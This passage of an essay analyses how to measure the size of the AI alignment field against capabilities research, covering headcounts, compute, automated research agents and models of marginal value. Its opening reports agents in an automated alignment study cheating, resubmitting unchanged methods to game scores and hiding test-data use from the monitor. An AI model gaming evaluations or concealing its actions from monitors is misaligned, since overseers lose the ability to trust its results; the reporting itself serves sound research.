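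The agents found methods that reduced all ten faults. The improvements carried over to tests the agents had never seen and to models up to 4.7 times larger, and they mostly persisted in simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 2.4% of 1,601 runs and excluded those runs. Some agents resubmitted an unchanged method to try to get a higher score by chance, and others hid their use of test data from the monitor.

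For comparison, 28 human researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety each had up to eight hours to propose a method. Their 30 ideas covered seven of the ten faults. On all seven, the agents' best method beat the best human idea, after an average of 6.4 hours of work. On deception, according to Anthropic, the agents closed 85% of the gap and the humans closed 20%.

Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison. The humans couldn't test and improve their ideas, which is most of what the agents did. The agents' result was also the best of roughly 150 scored methods, and the best of many noisy scores tends to be partly luck. A fairer test would give both sides the same number of attempts and the same chips. The study does show that agents can try far more methods than people can. Running the agent's model costs about $4 an hour, not counting the chips that train the target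 model, while the researchers were paid $150 an hour.

In an earlier experiment, in which humans did more, Anthropic gave nine agents the problem of training a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision, which the Superalignment team had studied in 2023. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, the agents closed 97% of the performance gap in 800 combined hours, using about $18,000 of compute. Two human researchers closed 23% in a week. Leike, by then at Anthropic, was one of the experiment's authors.

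### Catching up, or falling further behind

These results suggest that agents could let a small field catch up. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, who reported that earlier experiment in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, say that alignment progress is "bottlenecked by human researchers" and that they have far more promising directions than people to pursue them. If so, cheap agents supply the labor the field lacks. If a researcher's time costs $150 an hour, one hour of it would pay for about 37 hours of an agent's, before the cost of the training chips. On this reading, the field's headcount of a few hundred matters less each year, because each person can direct many agents.

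But capabilities researchers can use agents too, and the side with more compute can run more of them. With the strict headcount of 480 alignment researchers and the illustrative 10,000 capabilities researchers, the ratio is about 21:1. Adding agents equivalent to 100,000 researchers, divided 10:1 as compute is in Gan's scenario, gives capabilities the equivalent of 100,909 researchers and alignment 9,571. The ratio halves to about 10.5:1, while the gap grows from 9,520 to more than 91,000. As the number of agents grows, the human headcounts matter less and the ratio approaches the compute ratio.

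Both readings can be right about different things. Alignment gets about twenty times as much labour as before, which is good news under the absolute argument. Whether it gains on capabilities depends on how companies divide their chips and on whether agents are as useful in alignment as in capabilities. If agents were only half as useful in alignment, the 10:1 ratio would in effect be 20:1, about the same as the headcount ratio. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) asks whether models that now help to build their successors can give alignment researchers the same uplift.

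The August study can't answer it, because Chen and colleagues deliberately chose faults that public tests already measure. An agent can try 150 methods when a program shows within the hour which one worked. They set aside problems such as supervising systems more capable than the supervisor, partly because human judges could miss an agent's mistakes there. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that many important alignment tasks are of this kind. It warns that even if no agent sabotages the work, the research could look convincing while containing errors that neither people nor other agents notice, and a company would then release a misaligned system believing it was safe. Capabilities research is less exposed to this, since it is easy to see when a model fails to write working code.

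*Can we safely automate alignment research?*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, proposes a partial solution to the problem of judging AI agents' work. The field would first automate experimental work whose results people can check, then use those agents to improve the methods for judging everything else. The order in which the field automates its work would then matter as much as the number of agents it has. Human researchers would still have to decide whether to trust the agents' results, which the agents can't yet do themselves.

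### What would have to be measured

A replacement for the headcount ratio would need figures for people, compute, agents and results, sorted by the same rule on both sides.

| Input | What to record | What exists now |
|---|---|---|
| People | FTEs on safety and on capabilities | Counts of organisations and estimates of company staff |
| Compute | Chip-hours by purpose, with a rule for mixed work | One week at Anthropic |
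| Agents | Their compute by purpose, how closely people supervise them, and how long people spend checking | Anthropic's 2026 figures, only partly divided by purpose |
| Results | How far a given piece of safety work lowers the risk | Nothing beyond assumptions in models such as Gan's |

Compute is the most tractable of the four. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* estimates the total that five leading developers use. To show how that total is divided by purpose, Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that each company log every job that runs on its chips, convert different chips to a common unit and sort the jobs by purpose. Each company would then publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks, for an outside auditor to check. Sorting the jobs is the hard part. Dean and Larsen would count any job with some benefit to capabilities as capabilities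 work, even if it also helps safety. That is stricter than Anthropic's rule, which Soni describes only for work that helps both equally, so the same company would report a lower safety share under Dean and Larsen's rule.

They also expect companies to try to mislabel work or move it onto unreported chips, and think strong auditing could keep the error to about 6%. In their example of a company's report, research without significant benefit to capabilities takes 4% of compute. If the 6% means six percentage points of total compute, the error could be larger than the safety share itself.

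Gan's results suggest why the sorting is worth doing. Gan asked what a regulator would gain by learning certain facts before setting the shares. Learning whether safety work also advanced capabilities removed all 5.9 percentage points of catastrophe risk that the regulator's ignorance had added, while learning whether safety work was unusually unproductive made no difference to the worst outcome in the main case.

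The results row is furthest from being filled. Gan measures safety knowledge by how much it reduces the monthly chance of catastrophe. That is the right unit, but the paper estimates the value by fitting its model to forecasters' judgements. Nobody can yet calculate it from a laboratory's records, for human researchers or for agents.

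## What the size of the field implies about marginal value

The absolute argument uses the number of researchers in a field to estimate how much good one more would do, so it needs a rule connecting the two. McAleese gave one in his 2022 post to explain why he was counting researchers. He said the marginal value of work in an area is proportional to how neglected the area is. Whether that holds depends on how quickly returns diminish.

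### A product of three terms

80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* assigns units to importance, tractability and neglectedness so that people can multiply them. It calls importance "scale" and tractability "solvability."

- Scale = good done ÷ percentage of the problem solved
- Solvability = percentage of the problem solved ÷ percentage increase in effort
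- Neglectedness = percentage increase in effort ÷ extra person

Multiplying scale, solvability and neglectedness cancels "percentage of the problem solved", which is the denominator of scale and the numerator of solvability. "Percentage increase in effort" cancels in the same way between solvability and neglectedness, leaving good done ÷ extra person, which is marginal value.

Suppose, as an illustration, that the chance of an existential catastrophe is Aschenbrenner's 5% and that solving alignment completely would remove all of that risk. Each 1% of the problem solved then removes 0.05 percentage points. Suppose also that doubling the effort would solve 10% of the problem. A 1% increase in effort would then solve about 0.144% of it, rather than 0.1%, because the first people to join do more than the last. One person joining a field of 300 raises effort by 0.333%. Multiplying 0.05 by 0.144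 by 0.333 gives about 0.0024 percentage points, or one chance in 42,000 of preventing the catastrophe.

### When marginal value is proportional to neglectedness

In a field of n researchers, neglectedness is proportional to 1/n, so marginal value is proportional to 1/n only if scale and solvability stay the same as n changes. Scale does, because the harm of a catastrophe doesn't depend on how many people are trying to prevent it. Solvability stays the same only if a 1% increase in effort solves as much of the problem in a field of 3,000 as in a field of 30.

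Only logarithmic returns have this property. If progress is k·ln(n), where k is a constant, then one more researcher adds

k·ln(n + 1) − k·ln(n) = k·ln(1 + 1/n) ≈ k/n

The approximation is very close for any field of more than a few dozen people. With 300 people, the exact figure is 0.00333k, which equals k/300 to three significant figures.

Under McAleese's rule, growth from 300 to 600 researchers halves the value of the next one. In the illustration, the next researcher's chance of preventing the catastrophe drops from one in 42,000 to one in 83,000. By the same rule, if the 604 FTEs in *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* were only half of the real field, using that figure would overstate marginal value by a factor of two.

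A factor of two in the estimated number of alignment researchers matters little when comparing alignment with other problems. 80,000 Hours scores neglectedness on a scale where two points represent a factor of ten, so doubling a problem's full-time staff from 300 to 600 lowers its score from about 7.0 to about 6.4. The whole defensible range for alignment researchers, 480 to 2,600 FTEs, covers about 1.5 points. 80,000 Hours regards a difference of three points or fewer between two problems' total scores as a close call.

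80,000 Hours scores neglectedness by both staff and annual spending, and uses whichever makes the problem look less neglected. Its table treats 1,000 staff as equivalent to $100 million a year, or $100,000 per person. If alignment research cost, say, $300,000 per researcher including chips and offices, a field of 600 researchers would score like one of 1,800.

Counting more people doesn't always lower the estimate of marginal value, though. 80,000 Hours usually counts only people who work on a problem directly, and accounts for everyone else by lowering solvability. The loose count of 1,750 alignment FTEs, which includes outside authors at a quarter of their time, gives a marginal value of k/1,750. If we count only the 600 on McAleese's list, a 1% increase is six people, which raises total effort by just 0.34%. Solvability falls accordingly, so the marginal value is still k/1,750. Combining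 the narrow count with a solvability estimate meant for the broad one would make the result nearly three times too high.

### Where the logarithmic curve comes from

Owen Cotton-Barratt argued in 2015 for a "law of logarithmic returns" in fields that contain many separate problems. He assumed that the problems' difficulty varies smoothly over several orders of magnitude, that harder problems aren't systematically more valuable, and that no single discovery dwarfs the others. For example, a field might have ten problems that take one researcher-year each, ten that take 10 and ten that take 100. If researchers solve the easiest problems first, each batch of ten takes ten times as much work as the one before.

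Returns to research can be roughly logarithmic even if researchers don't choose their projects well. Cotton-Barratt compared people who always pick the problem with the best ratio of benefit to difficulty with people who know nothing about the problems and work on all of them at once. Returns were roughly logarithmic in both cases, at least in the middle of a field's life, but marginal value fell a little more slowly when people worked on everything at once. With 100 problems, each 5% harder than the last, going from 1,000 to 2,000 units of effort cut marginal value by a factor of 1.4, instead of the 2 that logarithmic returns would give. With 200 such problems, the factor was 1.9. He doubted that this exception mattered much, because it arises when a field runs out of problems, and real fields tend to find new questions as they grow.

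Drug research provides some evidence from outside the model. The United States has approved new drugs at a roughly steady rate while the resources going into research have grown exponentially, as a logarithmic curve would predict. Cotton-Barratt accepted that this might have other causes too.

His law relates progress to all the effort a field has ever received, whereas a headcount measures only current effort. In a field that grows at a constant rate, the two rise in proportion, so k/n still holds with a different k. But two fields with the same headcount can have accumulated different amounts of effort. A field that has grown at 21% a year to reach 600 people has accumulated about 3,100 researcher-years. One that has had 600 people for twenty years has accumulated 12,000, so another researcher-year there would be worth only about a quarter as much, and the older field is less neglected.

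### If alignment only pays off at the end

*Against neglectedness*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, questions whether diminishing returns apply to alignment. It distinguishes problems where each bit of progress does some good from problems where almost all the good comes when the work is finished, and it gives friendly AI as a possible example of the second kind. If alignment is that kind of problem and needs a fixed amount of work, then each hour counts equally, whether 300 or 600 people are already working on it.

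Nobody knows how much work alignment will take. Suppose the total could be anything from 3,000 to 3 million researcher-years, or about ten doublings, and that each doubling is equally likely to contain the true total. Each doubling of effort then has about a 10% chance of finishing the job, so expected progress grows with the logarithm of effort, even though actual progress comes all at once. The curve changes once people learn how difficult a problem is. One commenter on Thomas Kwa's *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)* (2022) pointed out that raising spending from $1 million to $2 million could never have delivered a covid vaccine to billions of people, while raising it from $100 billion to $200 billion could.

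Kwa's baseline is that each doubling of a field gives a 10% chance of a solution, and he argues that few solvable problems are ten times harder than that. A sceptic who thinks that doubling the number of alignment researchers would give only a 1% chance must also think that ten doublings, from 600 researchers to about 614,000, would give only about a 10% chance. Zeki found fewer than 614,000 people working visibly on AI in 21 countries.

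Kwa makes an exception for problems that may be impossible or that nobody knows how to attack. One of his readers reported that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the oldest alignment groups, saw no promising way to attack the core of the problem. If the institute is right, solvability is close to zero and the size of the field hardly matters. Another reader thought that very small fields are often small because they are hard. 80,000 Hours similarly warns that neglect is a good sign only if others are ignoring the problem for bad reasons.

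### Slower decline and rising returns

Other curves give different results. If progress is proportional to n^a, where n is the number of researchers, one more researcher adds an amount proportional to a·n^(a−1), so doubling the field multiplies marginal value by 2^(a−1).

Two values of a have some support. The first, 0.5, comes from a paper by Roland Wagner-Döbler, cited by Cotton-Barratt, which found that the number of first-rate contributors grows with the square root of the total number of contributors in new fields, but with its logarithm in mature ones. It is unclear how well the number of first-rate contributors measures progress. The second value is 0.625. *Pareto-Distributed Opportunities Imply Isoelastic Utility* reports that the grantmaker Open Philanthropy used an equivalent curve in 2021 to model the returns to donations through the charity evaluator GiveWell. That estimate wasn't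 about research, and Open Philanthropy treats returns to its own grants as logarithmic by default.

| Progress proportional to | Change in marginal value when the field grows from 300 to 600 | Error from counting 600 when there are 1,200 |
|---|---|---|
| ln(n) | Falls by 50% | Overstated 2 times |
| n^0.5 | Falls by 29% | Overstated 1.41 times |
| n^0.625 | Falls by 23% | Overstated 1.30 times |
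| n | No change | None |
| n^1.5 | Rises by 41% | Understated 1.41 times |

Alignment is a young field, so its total value may grow more like the square root of its size than the logarithm. In that case, someone who joined when the field had 600 researchers still added about 70% as much as someone who joined when it had 300.

The bottom row is an invented case of rising returns. Donny Feng argues that returns in most real fields follow an S-shaped curve, slow at first, then fast, then slow again. Early work may achieve little until somebody has paid the fixed costs, people get better at a job by doing it, and some things become more useful as more people adopt them. Feng's examples of that last effect include the internet and AI safety laws. A research field of 30 people may have nobody who can check a given result, and the 31st person could make several others more productive.

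80,000 Hours thinks returns might rise at very small scales, though it isn't sure, and expects rising returns to be more common within organisations than across whole problems. Most of the alignment organisations on McAleese's 2025 list have ten people or fewer, so a new colleague might add more to one of those teams than the last one did, even while returns diminish across the field because the easier projects get done first. Nobody has measured how returns change as the alignment field grows, but Wagner-Döbler's result is some evidence that they already diminish in new fields, only more slowly than in mature ones.

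### When a few people do most of the work

McAleese also tried to estimate how a field's output changes with its size. He used Lotka's law, an empirical rule that the number of people who publish X articles is C/X^a, where C is the number who publish one. Using six months of posts on the Alignment Forum, he set C at about 80 and found that a = 2.3 fitted best. By this formula, about 80 people wrote one post, 16 wrote two and 6 wrote three. Doubling C doubles each of these numbers, and therefore the total number of posts. McAleese concluded that output rises in proportion to the number of researchers, because growth adds productive and unproductive people in the same mix.

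McAleese's calculation makes posts proportional to researchers because doubling C without changing the exponent assumes that newcomers are as productive as the people already there. If posts measured progress, the 601st researcher would therefore be worth as much as the 301st. But McAleese warned that more posts wouldn't necessarily mean faster progress, and thought that extra researchers would help more if they could split large problems into parts. If returns are logarithmic, a field can publish twice as much while each new post adds half as much to progress.

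He misapplied Price's law, under which half of all contributions come from the square root of the number of contributors (20 people in a field of 400). He took it to mean that productivity rises linearly while the number of contributors rises exponentially, which would be a logarithmic curve. A reader pointed out that the square root of an exponential is still an exponential. When a field quadruples from 150 to 600, the square root doubles from about 12 to about 24, and it doubles again with the next quadrupling, whereas a logarithmic curve would add a fixed amount each time. Price's law supports at most the square-root row of the table, and only if each member of the productive core does as much in a large field as in a small one. The law describes how output is divided among people, so it can't determine total output.

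Unequal output does matter to a person deciding whether to join, because k/n is the value of an average newcomer. With an exponent of 2.3, about 70% of the people who post at all post only once, so a typical newcomer would fall short of the average and a few would far exceed it. 80,000 Hours says that a field's top performers often have 10 to 100 times as much impact as the median. Its rubric lets personal fit add up to four points, or a factor of 100, while the difference between 300 and 600 researchers is worth 0.6 points. *Against neglectedness* concludes that people should assess each cause together with the person who would work on it, rather than causes alone.

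### Whether to use the framework at all

The same essay makes a more basic objection that, since the middle terms cancel, one could just as well multiply and divide by the number of dragons in Westeros. It adds that solvability is undefined for a problem nobody has worked on, because any contribution would be an infinite percentage increase. After seeing a draft, 80,000 Hours replied that solvability is an elasticity.

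John Halstead, another critic, agreed that anyone who can fill in all three terms already knows the marginal value. He preferred to estimate the good done per dollar directly where possible, partly because a direct estimate doesn't assume diminishing returns. He still thought the framework was useful when no direct estimate was available. A commenter defended it on those grounds, using technical AI safety as an example. The commenter couldn't say how much of the problem another $100 would solve, but felt somewhat more confident guessing what doubling the number of researchers would do.

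That defence is reasonable, but it makes the headcount the least important part of the calculation. Going from 300 to 600 researchers changes the answer by at most a factor of two on any curve in the table, while Kwa's range for tractability covers a factor of 100. Halstead therefore wanted the discussion of important cases to focus on whether technical AI safety research can make progress.

### Capabilities researchers drop out

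The algebra confirms the earlier point that the absolute argument doesn't depend on the number of capabilities researchers. Marginal value depends on scale, solvability and n, the number of alignment researchers. If n is 300, the illustrative chance of preventing a catastrophe is one in 42,000 whether 10,000 or 100,000 people work on capabilities. The number of capabilities researchers could still affect marginal value through scale or solvability, if alignment work is worth less the faster capabilities advance, but that requires a separate argument.

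With 300 people in alignment and 100,000 in capabilities, one more person increases alignment effort by 0.33% or capabilities effort by 0.001%. The good she does in either field is that percentage times the good done by a 1% increase in the field's effort, which is scale times elasticity. She would therefore do 333 times as much good in alignment only if scale times elasticity is the same for both fields. People sometimes try to bring the ratio back by comparing the two percentages alone, which assumes that it is.

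There is no reason to expect a 1% increase in alignment research to do the same amount of good as a 1% increase in capabilities research. If the increase in capabilities research did 333 times as much good, through better medicines and cheaper goods, an additional researcher would be equally valuable in either field. If capabilities research does more harm than good, as many people who quote the ratio believe, then alignment research is better, and no positive ratio can express by how much.

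The same mistake would favour almost any tiny field. A problem with three people working on it has a neglectedness of 1/3, a hundred times that of alignment at 300, however little good solving it would do. Defining a problem narrowly also makes it look more neglected. Someone who counted only the ten people who work on, say, detecting dishonesty in models could make that problem look 30 times as neglected as alignment as a whole. 80,000 Hours advises assessing scale and neglectedness together for this reason, since solving the narrower problem would also do less good.

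## When relative size matters

The relative argument treats alignment as a race with capabilities research. It assumes that the outcome depends on how far alignment knowledge has advanced when dangerous capabilities arrive. If people could finish alignment afterwards, or if chip supply alone determined when dangerous systems appeared, the number of capabilities researchers would not affect how soon alignment has to be ready.

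The philosopher Nick Bostrom named the general idea "differential technological development." Even if nobody can stop a dangerous technology, people can try to speed up protective technologies so that they arrive first.

### A model of the race

Suppose capabilities researchers must get through a fixed amount of work before dangerous systems arrive, and C of them do it at a speed proportional to C^b. The time available is then proportional to 1/C^b. Suppose also that A alignment researchers add to alignment knowledge each year in proportion to A^a. Multiplying yearly progress by the number of years gives the knowledge available on arrival, which can stand for safety:

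S = A^a / C^b

The exponents are elasticities. One percent more alignment researchers raises S by about a percent, and one percent more capabilities researchers lowers it by about b percent. In logarithms,

ln S = a·ln A − b·ln C

so one more alignment researcher raises ln S by about a/A, the same shape as under logarithmic returns, and one fewer capabilities researcher raises it by about b/C.

In this model, one recruit to alignment does as much for safety as (a/b) × (C/A) departures from capabilities, which equals the headcount ratio C/A only if a = b. With 300 alignment researchers, 100,000 capabilities researchers and a = b, one recruit does as much as about 333 departures. Someone who moves from capabilities to alignment therefore does as much as about 334 departures, with 333 from joining alignment and one from leaving capabilities.

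| Exponents | Departures equal to one recruit, 300 against 100,000 | The same, 600 against 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| b = a/2 | 667 | 33 |
| b = a | 333 | 17 |
| b = 2a | 167 | 8 |
| b = 10a | 33 | 1.7 |

A commenter on LessWrong guessed that if the 20% of capabilities researchers most worried about alignment all left, progress towards AGI would slow by only 5% to 10%. The commenter reasoned that additional researchers bring diminishing returns and that computing power drives half of the progress. That guess puts b between about 0.2 and 0.4.

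Gan models compute instead of people, but the result is similar. Halving the compute for capabilities research delays the end of an 18-month period by 4.1 months, or 23%, which corresponds to a b of about 0.3. The delay would be 7.5 months if the total stock of chips did not grow. Growth shortens the delay because the slowed company reaches the later stages when chips are more plentiful.

If b is 0.3 and a is 0.5 (a square-root curve, which may suit a young field), one alignment recruit has the same effect as about 560 departures from capabilities research on the broad ratio. With 600 alignment researchers and 10,000 capabilities researchers, the figure is 28. These exponents make the case for recruiting stronger than the raw ratio does, but neither was measured on AI researchers.

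A recruit adds a/A, which, as in the absolute argument, does not depend on the number of capabilities researchers, C. But C can change how much a given percentage rise in S is worth.

Suppose S is the odds of avoiding catastrophe, so Aschenbrenner's 5% risk means odds of 19 to 1. If b is 1, doubling C halves the odds to 9.5 to 1 and raises the risk to about 9.5%. A recruit then prevents 1.8 times as much risk as before. If the risk starts at 95%, doubling C raises it to 97.4%, and a recruit prevents only about half as much as before, because catastrophe is now so likely that a small improvement in the odds rarely averts it. A widening ratio therefore gives optimists a stronger reason to join alignment research and pessimists a weaker one.

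### Balancing research results

Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022), in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, applied the idea of relative size to research results rather than to people. In their example, a researcher trying to raise a model's score on a safety metric could succeed by improving only the metric or by making the model more capable in general. Ren and colleagues later found the second effect in many safety benchmarks. Hendrycks and Mazeika called these general gains "capabilities externalities" and considered their effect on safety mixed, since a more capable model can avoid more mistakes but can also do more damage.

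Hendrycks and Mazeika suggested that researchers aim to "improve a safety-capabilities ratio". A researcher would measure how much a method raises a safety score, then check whether it also raises scores on ordinary tasks. They did this for anomaly detection, in which a model flags inputs unlike those it was trained on. More accurate image classifiers tend to detect anomalies better, but some methods improve detection without much gain in accuracy, so researchers can make progress on the safety goal separately.

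Truthfulness is a harder case. Hendrycks and Mazeika divided it into accuracy, calibration (being as confident as one's record justifies) and honesty. Making a model more accurate makes it more capable, so they advised safety researchers to work on calibration and honesty.

A benchmark test like this can show that a method has some spillover into capabilities, but not how many months sooner dangerous systems will arrive as a result. Estimating that requires including the spillover in the model of the race.

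### How much spillover cancels the gain

Suppose a new alignment researcher also does s times the capabilities work of an average capabilities researcher, and let C count all the capabilities work being done, whoever does it. She raises ln S by a/A and lowers it by s·b/C. The two cancel when

s = (a/A) / (b/C)

If a = b, the threshold is 333 with 300 alignment researchers and 100,000 capabilities researchers, and about 17 with 600 and 10,000. If b is twice a, the thresholds fall to 167 and 8.

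A threshold of 17 is much harder for the average alignment researcher to reach than it sounds. If all 600 had a spillover of 17, together they would do as much capabilities work as 10,000 people, which is all the capabilities work there is. The same is true of 300 people with a spillover of 333. For the average alignment researcher to do no good, the alignment field as a whole must be responsible for a fraction a/b of all capabilities progress, which is all of it if a = b and half if b = 2a. The headcounts cancel out, so this test gives the same result whether the ratio is 17:1 or 333:1.

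Particular projects could still do far more harm than the average project. The usual example is learning from human feedback, which helped turn raw text predictors into assistants that follow instructions. Nathan Labenz, host of The Cognitive Revolution, called it a safety technique that turned out to be "more of a utility driver than anything" in a January 2026 interview, *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*. He attributed the rush of people and money into AI partly to it. In 2022, Hendrycks and Mazeika argued that training a model on what users prefer across many tasks can amount to making it more intelligent, because users prefer smarter models.

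Ryan Kidd, MATS's co-executive director, accepted much of this. "All safety work is capabilities work," he told Labenz, because people are more willing to use a system they can steer, and then they want a faster one. But he thought the idea was already circulating and somebody else would soon have developed it. He was about 50-50 on whether the work had accelerated capabilities unnecessarily.

The model can be used to estimate how large the acceleration would have to be. Suppose, with invented numbers, that ten people developed the technique, that the alignment field otherwise had 300 people, that a is 0.5, and that dangerous systems were ten years away. Ten average researchers would raise S by about 1.6%, about as much as adding two months to the ten years. If the technique brought dangerous systems forward by more than two months, the lost time outweighed the ordinary work of ten people.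 This comparison leaves out any benefit the technique itself had for alignment, and Kidd thought it had opened up promising ways of building AI systems that could help with alignment research.

Two months is a low bar, and Kidd discussed a world in which the surge of interest after ChatGPT came one or two years later. He thought alignment would have gained little from the extra time because so few people were working on it. In his view, the field grew because AI became prominent, so a delay would mostly have kept the field small for longer.

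This reply depends on what makes the field grow. If it grows in response to capabilities, bringing everything forward by a year loses a year when the field has a few hundred people. If it grows by about 21% a year whatever happens in AI, the lost year is the last one before dangerous systems arrive, when the field is largest and would have done about a sixth of all the alignment work up to then. The evidence is mixed. Silva's count of safety papers more than tripled between 2023 and 2024, which fits Kidd's account. McAleese's fitted growth rates for researchers show no such jump, although he changed his assumptions between his two counts.

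Some forum participants apply the spillover argument to whole companies. They say that recruiting people to work on AI risk contributed to the founding of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, and that if those companies count, the recruiting has probably done more harm than good. Others reply that anyone who blames the movement for the companies should also credit it for the wider concern about catastrophic risk, without which the world would face the same systems less prepared. Both sides are arguing about the fraction a/b. If the movement was responsible for half of capabilities progress, the spillover could cancel its benefits.

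### Where a training programme's graduates go

In the hypothetical defence of MATS, 500 graduates join each side. Under the same model, going from 1,000 to 1,500 alignment researchers multiplies S by 1.5^a, and going from 10,000 to 10,500 capabilities researchers divides it by 1.05^b. If a = b, the result is the same as if 429 graduates had joined alignment and none had joined capabilities, so the 500 capabilities recruits cancel the effect of 71 alignment recruits. The programme would lower S only if b were more than 8.3 times a.

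MATS reports a much better outcome than an even split between safety and capabilities. It surveyed alumni of its first four programmes in 2024, and 72 replied. Of these, 49% were working or interning on alignment or control (keeping AI systems from doing harm even if they are misaligned), and 29% were doing alignment research independently. Only 1.4% chose "working/interning on AI capabilities". People who quote these figures in defence of the programme leave out the independent researchers and get about 3 people in capabilities for every 100 in safety.

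The 1.4% represents one person. MATS first published 7%, then corrected the figure after finding that it had included alumni outside the survey's scope. Two more alumni from the four programmes chose capabilities but replied too late for the statistics. Including them would raise the share to 3 out of 74, or 4.1%, although MATS objects that adding only those two would be misleading because it also left out other late replies.

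The label is also imprecise. MATS reports that the three people who chose capabilities described their jobs as "Alignment and pretraining at Anthropic", working on Anthropic's pretraining team, and working on startups meant to improve AI safety. Alumni on safety teams at the large AI companies generally chose alignment, although some of their work may also make the companies' models more capable.

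More than half of the alumni, about 85 people, didn't reply. If all of them had gone into capabilities, the totals would be 86 in capabilities and 56 in alignment. Adding these to the hypothetical workforce would raise alignment by 5.6% and capabilities by 0.9%, so S would still rise unless b were more than six times a. Later figures are far from that extreme. In its advertisement for the summer 2026 programme, MATS says that about 80% of alumni work directly in AI safety or security, and a 2026 forum comment gives a ratio of eight alumni in safety for each one in capabilities.

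In May 2023, MATS estimated that adding one of its median scholars to safety work was worth adding 5 to 10 median capabilities researchers. It argued that most capabilities researchers "do pointless stuff like image generation" and that safety has more easy problems left. With 300 alignment researchers, 10,000 capabilities researchers and equal exponents, the model gives an exchange rate of 33. The MATS estimate is therefore cautious, and would fit the model if b were about three to seven times a. The 2026 comment put the rate closer to 100, while allowing that 10 was reasonable.

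Even these comparisons credit MATS with everything its alumni do, rather than with the difference between that and what they would have done otherwise. MATS says that its median scholar is a master's or PhD student in machine learning, computer science, maths or physics, and that most would have ended up working in AI regardless. If so, most of those who went into capabilities would have done so anyway, and the programme did little harm by training them. But some of the alignment researchers might also have entered their field without MATS.

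That second possibility matters more because an alignment researcher counts for so much more in the model. The best evidence on it comes from the alumni. In the 2024 survey, 78% said a publication of theirs "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without the programme, and one said Apollo Research would not exist without it. Alumni may overstate the effect of a programme that funded and trained them, but its effect on alignment graduates would have to be very small for the capabilities graduates to outweigh it.

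### Growth models of safety effort

Economists have also modelled how a society should divide its effort between progress and safety, and have reached different conclusions about whether the division matters. According to Gan, Jones (2016) divides research between ideas that raise consumption and ideas that save lives. Aschenbrenner's 2020 growth model divides scientists between consumption and a stock of safety technology. In both models, if additional consumption loses value fast enough as people get richer, the best allocation shifts towards safety.

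These models provide a standard for judging whether safety's share is too small, which headcounts alone do not. But the standard depends on a society's wealth. A ratio that suits a poor society would be too high for a rich one, so a fixed target such as 10:1 can't be right at every level of wealth. Jones has since framed the question in absolute terms, asking how much to spend on reducing AI risk.

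A 2026 model by Trammell and Aschenbrenner treats technology as a single thing that can only go faster or slower, so the ratio has no role in it. In this model, faster development can lower the total risk if standing still is also dangerous. For example, a society that spends ten years at a level of technology with a 1% yearly chance of catastrophe faces more risk from that level than one that spends two years there. In that case, researchers leaving capabilities work could make things worse.

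Gan combines the two views. The chance of catastrophe in any month is

(state risk + step risk × pace of capabilities) × e^(−knowledge)

State risk is the risk from each month spent at a given level of capability, and step risk is the risk from each advance to a higher level. Safety knowledge reduces both in the same proportion. Slower capabilities research gives safety knowledge more months to build up before each level, but it also adds months of state risk. The simple A^a/C^b model leaves out the added state risk, so every researcher who leaves capabilities work counts as a gain.

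Gan's numbers provide a rough check on the assumption that a = b. In one allocation Gan examines, capabilities research gets 50% of compute and safety gets 14.8%, a ratio of 3.4:1. When a small share of compute is moved to safety, the reduction in total hazard is 25% larger if the share comes from capabilities research than if it comes from customers, because the move also slows capabilities. Adding one point of compute to safety therefore lowers the hazard about as much as removing four points from capabilities, close to the 3.4 that equal exponents would predict. This result is about compute, not people, but it suggests that the longer exposure doesn't overturn the simple model for compute.

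The largest gains in Gan's model come from doing more safety research without slowing capabilities. Taking compute from customers and using it for safety research, mostly early on, cuts the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 51%. With the same limit on how much service customers lose, the best schedule Gan tested that also cuts capabilities research lowers that probability by less than one more percentage point. Slowing capabilities becomes more worthwhile if customers can lose more service.

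Gan's model also shows why safety can change even when the ratio stays constant. In the model, safety knowledge grows with safety's share of compute, regardless of the total, while capabilities advance faster as the total grows. If both sides double their compute, the ratio stays the same, but dangerous systems arrive sooner and safety researchers have learned less by then. Under A^a/C^b, doubling the number of researchers on both sides likewise reduces safety whenever b is greater than a.

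### Alignment research that needs capable models

Many researchers disagree with the relative argument's assumption that capabilities progress only takes time away from alignment, because they need capable models to study. One LessWrong commenter compared alignment to safety research on nuclear fusion, which nobody can separate from research on making fusion work. Kidd's examples from the past few years included interpretability, which needed models with coherent concepts inside them, and debate, in which AI systems argue for opposing answers in front of a judge. The first interesting debate experiments had to wait until models could argue well enough. He also thought research on AI control could not have happened with smaller models.

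The model can include this effect by making the productivity of alignment research rise in proportion to C^c, because more capabilities researchers produce better AI models to study. S then becomes A^a / C^(b−c). If b is 0.3 and c is 0.2, the net exponent on C is 0.1, and with a at 0.5 and the 300 and 100,000 headcounts, one recruit to alignment is worth about 1,700 departures from capabilities instead of 560. If c is greater than b, departures from capabilities lower S. The more the two kinds of research complement each other, the less reason there is to discourage capabilities research, and the less a spillover from alignment work matters. The case for recruiting alignment researchers is as strong as before, since a/A doesn't change.

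Hendrycks and Mazeika disagreed with safety researchers who conclude that they should advance capabilities themselves. Capabilities research is "obviously not neglected", they wrote, so safety researchers can leave it to everyone else and study the resulting models. They also thought plenty of important safety problems didn't need better models. Kidd's experience partly supports them. He said people outside the large companies do excellent interpretability research on models a generation behind the best ones. But he thought research on using weaker models to supervise stronger ones does need newer models, because some of the worrying behaviour appears only in those.

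The commenter who guessed at the effect of a 20% departure also argued that the people who left would be the ones most worried about alignment. Those who remained would take it less seriously, including in the last years before AGI, when the commenter thought their attitude would matter most. But if everyone who left moved into alignment, a field of 300 would gain 20,000 researchers. With a at 0.5, S would rise about eightfold, far more than the 5% to 10% of extra time could achieve. The commenter didn't expect anything like that gain and thought the newcomers would "spin their wheels" until there were concrete systems to work on.

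## How many researchers would be enough, and whether the field can use more

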